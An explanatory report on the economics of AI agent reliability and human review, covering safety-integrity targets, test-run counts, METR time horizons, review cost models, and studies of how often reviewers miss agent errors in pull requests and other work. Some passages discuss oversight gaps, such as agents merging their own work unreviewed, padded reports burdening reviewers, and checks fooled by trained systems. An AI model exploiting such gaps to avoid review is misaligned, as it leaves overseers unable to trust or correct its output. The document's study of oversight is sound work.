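IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that closes a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). The target is an average probability of failing when needed for functions needed no more than once a year, and a rate of dangerous failures per hour for those that are needed more often or work continuously.

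| Level | Failures when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

A function qualifies for SIL 4 if its probability of failure is below 1 in 10,000. Rabanser and colleagues give the requirement as below 1 in 100,000, which is the strict end of the range.

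A safety function that works 90% of the time when needed reaches safety integrity level 1 (SIL 1), but it is a backup for rare events. If the pressure in a tank gets too high once in ten years and the safety valve fails to close one time in ten, the tank is left unprotected once a century on average. An agent with the same success rate that handles 1,000 requests a day fails about 100 times a day.

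The per-hour column is a better comparison for an agent that works all day. If its tasks take half an hour each and it succeeds at 99% of them, it fails once every 50 hours. Even if only one failure in 100 were dangerous, it would fail dangerously once every 5,000 hours, which is 20 times the highest rate SIL 1 allows.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expects each type of failure that would destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Regulators originally derived this target from a record of about one serious accident per million flight hours. They attributed about a tenth of these accidents to the aircraft's systems, which gives about one per ten million flight hours for all system failures together. They then assumed that about 100 possible failures could cause such an accident, which gives about one per billion flight hours for each.

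### Whether these targets can apply to agents

An engineer can define failure for a shutdown valve in one sentence, but even experts may disagree about which of an agent's results are failures. Maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human patches that their projects had already merged. The situations an agent may face are also much harder to list than the pressures a sensor must measure, because a customer can ask for anything.

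A bigger problem is that the numbers mainly describe random hardware failures, such as a worn valve sticking, whereas a software error recurs whenever the same conditions do. For software, IEC 61508 requires stricter development methods at higher levels rather than assigning a failure probability, and aviation takes a similar approach. Agents make some errors at random and repeat others, so a failure rate measured on one mix of requests holds only for similar mixes.

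The rate also holds only for the tested version. Pan and colleagues found a team that kept old models running because newer ones broke its agent's workflow. A company that replaces its model every few months would have to collect the evidence again each time.

Layers of protection are easier to borrow from safety engineering than its numbers are. Suppose an agent proposes a wrong payment once in 100 requests, and a conventional program blocks payments to accounts that are not on an approved list. If the program fails to block one wrong payment in 1,000, one request in 100,000 leads to a wrong payment. But if the agent tends to confuse two approved suppliers, the program will never block those wrong payments.

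Rabanser and colleagues suggest that companies set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a trial to live use, much as aircraft need certification. Each company could derive its minimum from its own L, so a universal number wouldn't be needed.

### How many runs it takes to show a rate

An agent with a success rate of exactly 99.9% has a 0.999^n chance of succeeding n times in a row. This chance falls below 5% at 2,995 runs. So if an agent completes about 3,000 runs without a failure, a tester can conclude with 95% confidence that its success rate is above 99.9%. Dividing 3 by the highest acceptable failure rate gives approximately the number of failure-free runs needed for this level of confidence.

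| Success rate to show | Runs needed with no failure | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 | about 47,400 |

Even the 20 attempts per task in Thinkingbox are too few to show that an agent succeeds at least 90% of the time on a single task, because an agent with a 90% success rate succeeds on all 20 about 12% of the time. Showing that an agent fails at most once in a billion hours would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years for a single agent.

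An agent also has to be much more reliable than the target to have a good chance of completing 2,995 runs without a failure. An agent with a true success rate of 99.95% meets the 99.9% requirement but would pass this test only 22% of the time. At 99.99%, it would pass 74% of the time.

The test runs have to reflect the requests that the agent will receive, and 3,000 runs may not do so if they consist of 30 tasks run 100 times each. If a type of request makes up 1% of real use, there is about a 75% chance that 30 randomly chosen tasks will not include it. If the agent always fails on that type, its true success rate is at most 99%, however well it does in the test.

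At $5 a run, 3,000 runs cost $15,000. Someone also has to check the results closely enough to catch failures that look like successes. If the checks miss half of the failures, 3,000 apparent successes support a success rate of only 99.8%.

### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

The success rate that a tester requires can greatly change a headline result. METR usually quotes its time horizons for a success rate of 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR fits a curve relating a model's success rate to the time a human expert needs for the task, then finds the task time at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

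GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate and 25 minutes at 80%, according to METR's 2025 figures, quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The required success rate can also change which model leads. Before GPT-5, Grok 4 had the longest horizon at 50%, with 1 hour 50 minutes compared with 1 hour 32 minutes for o3. At 80%, o3 and Claude Opus 4 shared the lead with 20 minutes.

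If GPT-5's curve keeps the same shape beyond 80%, its horizon would be about 9 minutes at 90% and half a minute at 99%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

An agent's success rate can differ widely between tasks whose length matches its 50% horizon. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third, failed in every run on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. METR runs each task six times, so succeeding in every run is weak evidence of high reliability.

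In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. If the ratio between GPT-5's two horizons still applied, a 50% horizon of 27 hours would correspond to an 80% horizon of about 5 hours. METR found that the 50% and 80% horizons grow at a similar pace. At the current pace, a user who needs an 80% success rate on a given task instead of 50% would therefore wait about nine months longer.

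The ratio is uncertain. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, longer tasks are barely harder for AI. GPT-5's 80% horizon lies in that range, so a small change in the success rate can move it a lot. Estimates of individual horizons can also be very imprecise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Growth rates are more certain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, changed how the analysis treats human completion times and found that the doubling time never moved by more than 10%.

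The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses an 80% success rate as its main threshold for hacking tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. An attacker who can retry may need a much lower success rate. As of November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of tasks models can complete was doubling every 8 months at both the 50% and 80% thresholds, which supports METR's view that the two task lengths grow together. The choice of threshold matters less once a model solves nearly every task in the test. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt.

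Horizons are much shorter on real work than on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, extrapolated from other benchmark scores, with internal data from OpenAI and Google. Naam calculates that this horizon is 133 times OpenAI's internal one and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons are about 12 minutes and 9 minutes.

The 26.7-hour figure is probably too high, since it nearly equals the longest 50% horizon that Kinniment and colleagues measured. When Naam compares estimates for the same models, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. Some of the companies' internal tasks may also have been impossible, as Naam discusses. But a large gap remains, and even in OpenAI's own data, the horizon depends on the required success rate. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour tasks, so their 50% horizon is probably around two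 hours, about ten times their 80% horizon.

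## Cost models of human review

Suppose a person would do a task for $200, an agent run costs $5, and an unnoticed failure costs $2,000. Without review, the agent has to succeed about 90% of the time to be worth using. Now suppose a person reviews every result for $60 and catches 80% of the errors. Each caught error means redoing the task for $200. An *escaped error*, a wrong result that passes review and goes into use, still costs $2,000.

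Each task then costs $65 for the run and the review. A failure adds 0.8 × $200 + 0.2 × $2,000 = $560 on average, so the expected cost is 65 + 560(1 − p) dollars, where p is the agent's success rate. This is below $200 when p is above about 76%. Above about 96%, errors are so rare that the review costs more than it saves.

| Success rate | No review | Reviewer catches 80% | Perfect reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
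| 50% | $1,005 | $345 | $165 |
| 76% | $485 | $199 | $113 |
| 90% | $205 | $121 | $85 |
| 96% | $85 | $87 | $73 |
| 99% | $25 | $71 | $67 |

At a 90% success rate, an agent loses $5 per task without review and saves $79 with it. With a perfect reviewer, a failure costs only the $200 for redoing the task, and the agent saves money at any success rate above 32.5%.

The reviewer's accuracy matters more than the price of review. Halving the cost of review lowers the 76% threshold to 71%, while halving the share of missed errors lowers it to 64%. A reviewer who catches fewer than about 34% of errors is never worth $60, whatever the success rate, because either skipping the review or giving the whole task to a person is always cheaper.

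Some parts of a result can also need more review than others. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule for single fields in a document, such as an amount or a date. Review is worth its cost if the chance that the field is correct is below 1 − r − c/L, where r is the chance of an error remaining after review, c is the cost of review and L is the cost of an error. If a review costs $2 and leaves a 1% chance of error, a field whose error would cost $1,000 needs review unless the software gives it at least a 98.8% chance of being correct. If the error would cost only $20, the threshold is 89%.

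### Why more attempts soon stop paying

Human review raises the cost of another attempt at the same task from $5 to $65. A success saves $200 of work, so if the reviewer makes no mistakes, the attempt is worth paying for only if its chance of success is above 32.5%.

Each failure also suggests that the agent can't do the task. For agent C, whose p is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, the chance that the first k attempts all fail is 1/(k + 1). After k failures, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is therefore 1/(k + 2).

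| Attempt | Chance of success | Expected saving | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/2 | $100 | $65 |
| Second, after one failure | 1/3 | $67 | $65 |
| Third, after two failures | 1/4 | $50 | $65 |

A second attempt lowers the average cost per task only from $165 to about $164, and a third doesn't pay for itself. Continuing until an attempt passes would cost far more, because a few tasks are nearly impossible and the expected number of reviews, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, grows without limit. If the reviewer catches only 80% of errors, even the first attempt doesn't pay, since its 50% chance of success is below the 76% threshold.

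With a free and exact automatic checker, each attempt would cost only $5, and up to 38 attempts would be worth making. The average cost would fall to about $26 per task.

### OpenAI's estimate for office work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations, combines measured review times with a similar calculation. On average across 220 tasks, doing the work took an expert 404 minutes and cost $361, while assessing a model's result took 109 minutes and cost $86. In the "try, then fix" scenario, the expert runs the model, reviews the result and does the task personally if the result isn't good enough.

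The table shows how many times cheaper this is than an expert working alone. A win means graders preferred the model's result to a human expert's.

| Model | Win rate | Model's price alone | One try, then fix | Unlimited tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

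Including the cost of review and repairs reduces GPT-5's cost advantage from 474 times to 1.18 times. At these review costs, a model has to win about 24% of the time to save any money. GPT-4o won less often than that, so using it made the work more expensive.

The figure for unlimited tries assumes that the win rate stays the same after every failure. If GPT-5 always won on the same 39% of tasks and never on the others, more tries would only add reviews, and the best ratio would be 1.18. The true figure probably lies between 1.18 and 1.63. Patwardhan and colleagues think their formula understates the benefit of using the model in one respect, because a professional would improve the instructions after a failure and review the next result faster.

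The standard for success is also strict, since a usable result counts as a failure if it is slightly worse than the expert's. When other experts rated a sample of GPT-5's losing results, only about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If the reviewer accepted everything else, at most about 18% of tasks would need redoing, and one try would be about 2.4 times cheaper than having an expert do the task.

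Other assumptions favour the model. The calculation assumes the reviewer makes no mistakes, although two experts comparing the same results agreed only 71% of the time. It also leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. About 3% of the ratings of GPT-5's losing results were "catastrophic", which implies that up to 1.8% of all its results were. If reviewers missed a fifth of those and each missed one cost about $15,000, the losses would cancel the $54 that GPT-5 saves per task.

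Newer models would win more often, but review time still limits the gain. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) calculates that GPT-5 could make this work at most 3.6 times faster, even if every result were right. The limit could be somewhat higher in practice because the graders ranked two or more results side by side, which may take longer than checking one.

### How much to check

The models so far assume that the reviewer does the same check every time. Lijo instead models a reviewer who decides how long to check, and assumes that the chance of missing an error falls exponentially with time. The reviewer should stop when further checking costs more than the harm it is likely to prevent. The remaining risk of error at that point is the same however good the agent is.

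Applied to the $200 task, with a check that catches 80% of errors for $60, the model gives these amounts:

| Agent's success rate | Best amount to spend on review | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | $93 | 2.1% |
| 90% | $59 | 2.1% |
| 95% | $33 | 2.1% |

A better agent makes the work cheaper, but the results contain as many errors as before until the agent succeeds more than about 98% of the time, when checking stops. To reduce escaped errors before that point, a company has to make errors easier to find, for example by having the agent link every figure to its source. Adjusting the amount of review also lowers the success rate at which the agent starts to save money, from 76% to about 71%. The constant escaped-error rate of 2.1% depends on the exponential assumption, and Lijo shows that the rate changes when errors become easier or harder to find as checking goes on.

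Longer results need more checking. In an example from *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026), a document is equally likely to contain two false claims or none. A reader who checks claims at random and finds no errors can be 80% sure that a ten-claim document has none after checking five claims, but would have to check 40 claims in an 80-claim document. An agent that pads its reports therefore creates more work for the reviewer.

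A company can save money by reviewing only doubtful results, if the agent's confidence helps to identify them. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 750 clinical audits, in which an agent answers a question such as whether a patient's kidneys were injured after a scan. GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. Meeting a 76% reliability target required people to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and 29.6% of Claude Sonnet 5's, so GPT-5.4 needed about a third more human review despite its slightly higher success rate.

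Those shares are larger than the minimum needed to reach 76%. A perfect reviewer who checked cases at random would need to see only about 12% of GPT-5.4's cases. Chatrath and colleagues also require statistical evidence from cases not used to choose the review policy, so the policy must exceed the target by a margin. *The Checking Problem* (2026) similarly sets its confidence threshold on half the cases and tests it on the other half. A threshold chosen with knowledge of the actual errors would understate how much review any company would need.

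### When employees and employers want different amounts of checking

The reviewer often bears only part of the cost of an escaped error. Suppose an employee bears $500 of the $2,000 but does all the reviewing and redoing. Checking is then worthwhile for the employee only if the agent succeeds less than 75% of the time, while for the company it is worthwhile at success rates up to 96%.

A more reliable agent can therefore lead to more escaped errors and higher costs. If the agent's success rate rises from 70% to 80%, the employee stops checking, and escaped errors rise from 6% of tasks to 20%. The total cost per task rises from $233 to $405. Even at 70%, the company would have preferred the employee to do the task by hand for $200.

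Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, prove a more general version of this conflict. In their model, a worker chooses how much to delegate and how carefully to check. In the basic version, the best choice is always to delegate everything or nothing, so a tiny change in the worker's skill or the agent's quality can cause an abrupt switch from manual work to unchecked delegation. As agents improve, more workers who are poor at checking make that switch. Slightly better checking skills can also lower quality if they lead a worker to delegate before the checks are good enough. These effects can occur even when workers aren't lazy and judge the agent accurately.

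Employers can respond by paying for checks they can observe. In the model, this leads more workers to check what they delegate. Paying more for correct results has mixed effects, depending on the worker's abilities.

Huang and colleagues illustrate their model with records of one clinician reading 38 chest X-rays. Working alone, the clinician got all 14 diagnoses right in 44.7% of cases, compared with 39.5% when using AI and 36.8% for the AI alone. The clinician took about a third less time with AI and, according to the model, detected only about 9% of the AI's errors. The drop in accuracy amounts to two cases, so the example shows how to apply the model but doesn't test it.

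### Whether checking will stay expensive

Cheaper runs barely help once a person reviews every result. If runs of the agent became free, the threshold for the $200 task would fall only from 76% to 75%. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a theory of the whole economy on this imbalance. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying it is

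expert's wage × time until the truth about the result emerges / expert's experience

The time it takes to discover an error varies widely. A compiler reports one within milliseconds, while finding out whether a start-up was a good investment can take years. Experts can recognise a bad result earlier, but they also charge more. As automation gets cheaper, companies can afford to automate more tasks whose results are too expensive to verify. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to use agents for these tasks anyway and check only samples, because much of the harm from errors falls on others. They also warn that automating junior jobs removes the practice through which people become expert reviewers.

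The widening gap follows from an assumption in the equations that computing power lowers the cost of automating but not the cost of human verification. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026) describes the time a person needs to check work as "fixed by biology". But people can arrange work so that each check covers less, and software can do part of the checking.

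### Splitting a long task into checked pieces

Long tasks are good candidates for smaller checks, because a failure discovered at the end wastes the whole run. *Agent Economics* (Stakenborg, 2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a rough estimate that assumes an agent's chance of success halves with every five hours of task length. The agent would then complete a 24-hour task 3.6% of the time, and each success would cost 4.3 times as much as a person's work, counting all the failed attempts.

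Stakenborg estimates that splitting the task would reduce this to between one and two times the human cost, but the post's own table implies about 35% of the human cost. Six four-hour pieces at $195 each, plus $75 for the handoffs, come to about $1,250, compared with $3,600 for a person.

An update, *on economics of a s i agents*, assumes that the risk of failure per hour declines as a run goes on, which fits the available data about as well. It also charges for reviewing every attempt, at 20% of the time a person would need for the task. Take an 80-hour task and an agent that succeeds half the time on 40-hour tasks:

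| | Chance of success per attempt | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|
| A person | – | $12,000 |
| Agent, whole task | 32% | $11,741 |
| Agent, eight checked 10-hour pieces | about 75% for each piece | about $5,100, plus coordination |

The saving comes from the checks between pieces, which limit the work lost in a failure to ten hours. Splitting a task without checks makes success less likely, because each new run goes through the risky early hours again. In another of the update's examples, an agent completes a 160-hour plan 16.1% of the time in one run, but if the plan is split into ten separate 16-hour runs, all ten succeed only 2.6% of the time.

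The update started from a 50% time horizon of five hours in February 2026 and projected 20 hours by April 2027. Progress was faster than projected. Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours in November 2026. By the update's formulas, the 80-hour task would cost about $16,800 if an agent with a 27-hour horizon did it in one piece and about $5,400 if the task were split into eight, so whether the agent is worth using can depend on splitting the task.

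These cost estimates are probably too low for many tasks. The formulas assume a perfect reviewer and the same chance of success on all tasks of equal length, but GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of the tasks of similar length that METR tested. Retrying a piece of work that the agent always fails adds a review each time and gains nothing, so a person should take over after one or two failures. The pieces also have to fit together, and some work, such as designing a system or choosing a research direction, is hard to divide.

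### Cheaper automatic checks

Software can also screen attempts before a person sees them, so several attempts need only one human review. In the earlier example of verifier errors, an agent with a 30% success rate needed about three attempts to get a result accepted, and that result was 79% likely to be right. If the verifier is a $1 automatic check on the $200 task and a person reviews only the accepted result, the expected cost is $193, compared with $457 without the screen.

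That small saving depends on the person catching 80% of the errors that get past the software. If those errors are harder to spot and the person catches only 70%, the cost rises to $230 and using the agent no longer saves money. Catalini and colleagues accept that AI checks will get cheaper as computing power grows, but expect them to give false confidence because agents and AI checkers share blind spots. The small models in Jin and colleagues' study accepted most of their own wrong answers, which supports this concern.

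Automatic checks are already cheap. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026), an agent with one AI critic and one round of review cost $0.47 per attempt, including revisions. But it was right only 62.7% of the time, so someone would still have to find the wrong results.

The accuracy of automated review depends on how the software checks. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a method that checks a mathematical solution by breaking it into parts, proposing possible errors and testing whether they are real. With the same amount of computing, it rejected more of the wrong solutions than a vote over repeated verdicts. On *GDPval*'s office tasks, an automatic grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% agreement between experts. However, the grader judges which of two results is better, which is easier than certifying that one is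 safe to use, and OpenAI does not treat it as a full substitute for experts.

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) argues that cheap and trustworthy checkers exist only for formal work such as proofs, running programs and games. Its standard requires a checker to withstand a system trained to fool it. A company choosing among a few attempts by an ordinary agent doesn't need a standard that strict.

An experiment by Lijo suggests that some routine checks can also be automated. An AI reviewer compared the nine figures in each AI-written business brief with company filings. It let no wrong figures through when it knew the writer's error rate and that rate was high enough to justify checking. When told the error rate was a tenth of its true value, it checked seven fewer figures and let an error through in 22.5% of the briefs. A company can avoid that failure by requiring the software to check every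 figure. The human reviewer can then spend the time judging whether the brief uses the right figures and draws sensible conclusions from them.

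## Human review in trials and in the field

In the cost models, a reviewer takes a known amount of time and catches a known share of errors, such as 80% for $60. Trials and project records show how long people actually spend checking AI output and how many errors they miss.

### METR's trials of experienced developers

The best-known trial of AI-assisted programming tested tools from the first half of 2025 and is now out of date. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 developers work on 246 tasks in large open-source projects they knew well. They randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI, usually the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed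 it had made them 20% faster.

Reviewing AI output explains only part of the slowdown. Screen recordings of 44 tasks showed that developers working with AI spent about 9% of their time reading and cleaning up its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Three quarters said they read every line of AI-written code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. Without that review time, tasks done with AI would still have taken about 8% longer than tasks done without it.

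Lijo reanalysed the public data and got a slowdown of 19% or 24%, depending on the kind of average. The developers did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so the data can't show which tasks AI sped up. The share of tasks that it sped up could be anywhere between 3% and 82%.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimated that AI shortened tasks by 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer) and by 4% for the new ones (from 15% shorter to 9% longer). METR calls these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of developers held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks in the no-AI group. Some ran several agents at once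 and couldn't say how long a single task had taken.

A newer, much higher estimate comes from Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, who calculated in July 2026 that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Others at METR disagree. Kwa starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024, and assumes that the code is as good and as concise as before. Few teams could read every line at that volume. A team of fixed size that used to spend 10% of its time reading new code would need 80% to read eight times as much at the same pace.

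### Who reviews agents' code

On GitHub, a person or an agent proposes a change in a pull request, which others can read and comment on before someone merges it. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) reports on 230 agent pull requests that projects merged between 7 May and 5 June 2026. No human reviewer took part in 44.3% of them. The projects belonged to organisations or had at least ten stars, which users give to projects they like.

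*An Empirical Study of Tests in Agentic Pull Requests* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026) measured how quickly people or software closed 31,284 agent pull requests, mostly from the first seven months of 2025. The times include rejected pull requests.

| Agent | Merged with a human reviewer, 2026 | Median time to merge, 2026 | Median time to close, 2025, without tests | Median time to close, 2025, with tests |
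|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 87.5% | 4.3 hours | 34 minutes | 7 hours |
| GitHub Copilot | 78.3% | 43 minutes | 5.5 hours | 24 hours |
| Devin | 41.7% | 17 minutes | 3.4 hours | 39 hours |
| OpenAI Codex | 38.7% | 11 minutes | 2 minutes | under 1 minute |
| Jules | 37.5% | 1.2 hours | – | – |
| Claude Code | 33.3% | 25 minutes | 1 hour | 4.2 hours |

The 2026 review shares come from an average of only 38 pull requests per agent, so the agents' ranking could easily change in another month.

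The median Codex pull request with tests changed 133 lines, too many to review on GitHub in under a minute. The developer may have read the code in Codex before opening the pull request, or may not have read it at all. Codex pull requests with tests that responded to a reported issue took a median of about 18 hours to merge, so many of the instant merges may come from people who use an agent on their own projects and have no other reviewer.

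Larger datasets show even less human review. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 agent pull requests in projects with at least 100 stars. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review, 22.7% were reviewed only by AI, and 15.9% had some human participation in the review.

Agents are not the main reason for the low figure. In projects that received pull requests from both agents and people, humans took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the human ones. The content of the reviewers' comments differed more. About 26% of human comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, such as a command to fix a formatting error, compared with less than 2% of human comments on people's work.

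These shares can vary greatly with the definition of human review. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) starts with 11,048 closed pull requests from the same database, in projects with at least 500 stars. It excludes 1,249 that have no human comments and counts the remaining 89% as human-reviewed.

### Why a merge is weak evidence of a check

A merge shows only that a person or program with permission merged the change. Amplifying warns that an agent with a high merge rate and a low review rate is merging its own work. Amplifying also leaves the author of a pull request out of its count of reviewers, so a developer who runs an agent, reads all its code carefully and then merges it can leave the same record as one who reads nothing.

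Recorded reviews can also overstate how carefully people checked the code. Duma and colleagues count short remarks such as "LGTM" ("looks good to me") as human review because they couldn't reliably separate them from technical comments. A reviewer who writes "LGTM" may have studied the code for an hour or only glanced at the title.

Whether a project merges a change also depends heavily on who submits it. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) compared 64 features of 40,214 pull requests and found that the submitter's attributes mattered most to the outcome, for both people and agents. The mix of projects also affects merge rates. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) found that projects merged 87.4% of pull requests from agents that did not disclose themselves and 78.9% of those from people. Within the same project,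 however, the agents' merge rate was 4 percentage points lower. Their overall rate was higher because they were used more in projects that merge nearly everything.

A rejection doesn't show that anyone checked the work, either. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study in which most rejected agent pull requests had no review comment on any line of code. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites another study, in which only 35.7% of rejections reflected a clear failure by the agent.

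Later fixes give more evidence of what reviewers missed. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that 4.5% of 4,505 merged agent pull requests needed a fix to that specific change within 30 days. Over a shorter period for which they also had human data, the shares were 3.7% for agents and 2.3% for people. Within the same projects, the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times as high for an agent's change as for a person's.

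These shares are a minimum for errors that escaped review, because someone has to notice a bug before fixing it. Some flaws may never cause a visible fault, such as the poor code that led METR's maintainers to reject many patches that passed tests. The agents in the follow-up study date from 2025, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes.

### How many errors reviewers catch

Experimenters can plant errors to measure directly how well reviewers detect them. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct on two tasks, failed the automatic checks on two, and passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements on the other two. The researchers told participants in advance that the checks covered only basic functionality.

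Participants fixed 10 of the 36 hidden defects (28%) in the first half of the experiment. After seeing how their solutions had actually performed, they fixed 18 of 35 (51%) in the second half. Across both halves, beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The rate ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so a reviewer's average detection rate may be a poor guide to how often they catch a particular kind of error.

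Participants' confidence gave little warning that they had missed a defect. In 34 of 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so longer checks might not have caught the remaining defects. Participants who fixed the defect also spent more of their time not typing (62%, compared with 43% for those who missed it), presumably reading or thinking.

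Reviewers outside programming also miss many errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the ratings that were off by four points and 29% of those off by two.

On hard questions where the AI had low confidence, participants in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when the suggestion was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Only 29% of those who rejected a wrong suggestion found the right answer.

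The way software presents an answer can reduce over-reliance. The fact-checkers in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) did best when an AI assistant showed them only the evidence it found, without a verdict. This raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on claims the AI judged correctly. On claims it got wrong, their accuracy was 64.0%, about the same as the 61.5% they scored without help. Explanations can increase over-reliance. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI answers more efficiently when they had an AI-written explanation, but were worse at detecting errors.

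Reviewers did better in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), where people used an AI assistant to check court cases in which the defendant had not responded. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes, and its correct advice improved their accuracy by more than its wrong advice reduced it. They judged each legal requirement separately, which may have made errors easier to find than in a whole program.

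### Whether people check less as agents improve

In the Python experiment, participants seemed to become less vigilant soon after a visible failure. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The difference held up after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for task difficulty, though only six people did those 11 tasks. The result shows how quickly the effect of a visible failure can fade, but not how people treat a better agent over months, because the researchers didn't vary the agent's overall success rate.

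Twelve regular AI users they interviewed beforehand described something similar. One checked the system's work at first, then stopped after deciding it was doing a good job. Others checked important work carefully and chose not to check the rest, which can be sensible.

Other research gives reasons to expect less checking. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence that human inspectors are more likely to miss rare faults. It also cites a model by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI becomes more accurate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when a correction took extra work or when they had a favourable attitude towards AI. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that developers who struggled to review an agent's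 code sometimes treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct, but the code with hidden defects in the Python experiment also passed its tests.

Less checking can cancel most of the benefit of a better agent. Suppose an agent's success rate rises from 80% to 90%, but the share of errors its reviewer catches falls from 50% to 10%. The share of tasks with uncaught errors then falls only from 10% to 9%. If the success rate rose to 98% instead, that share would fall to 1.8%, even with the reviewer catching only 10% of errors.

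### When cheap generation meets limited review

The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, used to pay for reports of security vulnerabilities. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), lead developer Daniel Stenberg wrote that about 20% of that year's reports were AI-written junk and only about 5% described a real vulnerability, down from more than 15% in earlier years. Each report occupied three or four members of the seven-person security team for half an hour or more, because ignoring a real vulnerability could be dangerous.

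At 5%, the team had to read about 20 reports to find one vulnerability, which took at least 30 to 40 hours. The sender could produce a report in minutes and lost nothing if it was wrong. curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. But AI also helped people find real bugs in curl. In autumn 2025, the researcher Joshua Rogers sent the maintainers a list of possible faults that AI tools had found, which led to about 50 fixes.

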